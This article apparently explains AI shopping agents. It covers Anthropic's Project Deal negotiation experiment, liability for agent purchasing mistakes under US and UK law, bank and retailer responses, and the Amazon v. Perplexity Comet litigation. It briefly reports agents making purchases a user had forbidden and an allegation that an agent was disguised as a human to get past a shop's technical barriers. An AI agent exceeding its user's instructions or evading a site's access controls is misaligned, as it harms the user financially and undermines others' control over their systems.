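In Anthropic's later trading experiment, Project Deal, agents represented both buyers and sellers. Claude interviewed 69 employees about belongings they wanted to sell and things they might want to buy. Each employee had a budget of 100 dollars. The agents then negotiated with one another without asking their users to approve each offer, and made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total.

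Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which the larger model Claude Opus 4.5 represented some employees and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 represented others. Those with Opus got better prices, typically by a few dollars per item, but employees rated their deals about equally fair whichever model they had. A shopper with a weaker agent may therefore pay slightly more on each purchase without realizing it.

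The participants were colleagues who traded inexpensive goods, so the price differences might not hold for a car or a flat. Developers have since released successors to all the main models in these experiments, so the failures of Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o in particular are weak evidence of how often a current agent would lose money. But the experiments revealed problems that a standard test of prompt injection would miss, such as a preference for the first offer.

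### Who pays for a mistake?

The law treats an unauthorised payment differently from one that the customer authorised but regrets. If a thief uses a stolen card number, the payment is unauthorised. Nadia's agent had permission to buy boots and bought the wrong ones, so her case looks much more like an authorised purchase that went wrong.

In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to 50 dollars. With a debit card, she can lose more if she reports the problem late. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US banks, concludes that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes despite these limits. It explains that a customer may be liable if she gives her card or payment credentials to another person who then makes payments she didn't intend.

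That rule was written for people, and an agent isn't legally a person. A bank could argue that the agent is a tool, so its payment counts as the customer's own. The customer could reply that she never authorised this payment. In the shirt example, she had forbidden it, but she might still lose because she had given the agent access to her account. Until a court or regulator decides, customers can't be sure that the usual limits protect them.

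UK law also requires banks to refund unauthorised payments in most cases. The customer may have to pay up to £35 if someone used a lost or stolen card, and more if she was grossly negligent or acted fraudulently. A bank can't prove that she authorised a payment merely by showing that someone used her card details. It is unclear how this applies when she gave the details to an agent, and doing so might also breach her duty to keep them safe.

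Other consumer rights may be more useful for the boots. A UK shopper can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though she may have to pay for the return. If the shop described the boots wrongly and they cost more than £100, she can also claim against her credit card company. US cardholders can dispute a charge for goods that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, but federal law gives them no general right to return something bought online. In the US, Nadia would probably depend on the shop's return policy if the page accurately described the boots as "water-resistant".

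Some companies have started to set their own rules. CBS News reports that American Express has announced it will protect eligible customers from charges related to "AI agent error" if they use particular agents. This could cover the gap in the law, but much depends on what counts as an error. Buying two pairs of boots instead of one clearly does, but it is less clear whether a poor choice between two similar pairs would.

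Retailers may put the risk on the shopper instead. Under Target's terms, revised in 2026, if a customer connects an outside agent to her account, the agent's purchases count as authorised by her. Target doesn't guarantee that the agent will act as she intends. These terms help Target because the shop often can't see what the customer asked the agent to do. But the customer can't see how the agent reached its decision. The agent's provider can, but it doesn't necessarily bear the loss.

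On 22 September 2026, six banks warned that agents could increase fraud, scams and disputes. They were ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest. In a report quoted by PYMNTS, they called the allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient" and criticized dispute procedures for leaving out some of the companies involved. In the boots example, the agent's provider could be left out, because chargebacks mainly involve the shopper's bank and the shop.

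The banks also object to agents that type card details directly into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction and to explain more about how it makes decisions. Disclosure seems fairly easy, since AP2 already allows a payment to carry a signal that an agent was involved. Explaining an agent's decision is much harder, because its own account of its reasons may be unreliable.

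The concerns are reasonable, but the banks have interests of their own. They usually handle complaints about cards, and they could lose business if agents used other ways to pay. Shops are uncertain too. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that most of the 100 senior finance and risk managers surveyed at UK online retailers were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

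Shoppers can reduce their own risk. ConsumerAffairs recommends that they approve each purchase, set a firm spending limit and keep a copy of the instructions they gave the agent. The copy would help Nadia most, because her mandates don't contain the word "waterproof".

### Can a shop refuse a customer's agent?

A shop may not want to deal with an agent, even if the shopper has given it permission. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose built-in agent can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the agent as a human user to get past Amazon's technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising and its efforts to sell customers more expensive products.

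Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that forbids unauthorized access to a computer. The Ninth Circuit appeals court had held earlier, in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, that users' permission was not enough once Facebook had told a company to stop accessing its site. On 9 March 2026, a district judge applied that reasoning to Comet and temporarily barred it from customers' Amazon accounts.

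On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith (2026). Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the result depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and communicates with Amazon. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Because those servers never contact Amazon's, the court found that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

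Amazon had argued that Perplexity was responsible because its servers sent the agent instructions for navigating the site. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Perplexity compared the agent to browser features that fill in a user's address. The comparison is weak in one respect, because those features don't choose what to buy. But the court also worried that Amazon's interpretation of a criminal law could expose ordinary users to prosecution, which seems a stronger reason to read the law narrowly.

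The court found only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed against Perplexity under this law and its Californian equivalent, and it limited its decision to the evidence presented. The ruling doesn't establish that a user's permission overrides a shop's refusal. The result could be different for an agent that runs on its provider's servers and logs into Amazon from there.

Shops can forbid agents in their terms of service or try to block them technically. Schemes such as Visa's help legitimate agents identify themselves, but they could also help shops exclude those agents. A shopper who wants to compare prices everywhere may then find that her agent can buy only from shops that have a deal with its provider.

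Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the August ruling, but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then pursued an amended lawsuit in the district court. The judge removed some of it but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, a decision the legal news service Law360 reported on 1 December (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether Perplexity broke the law.
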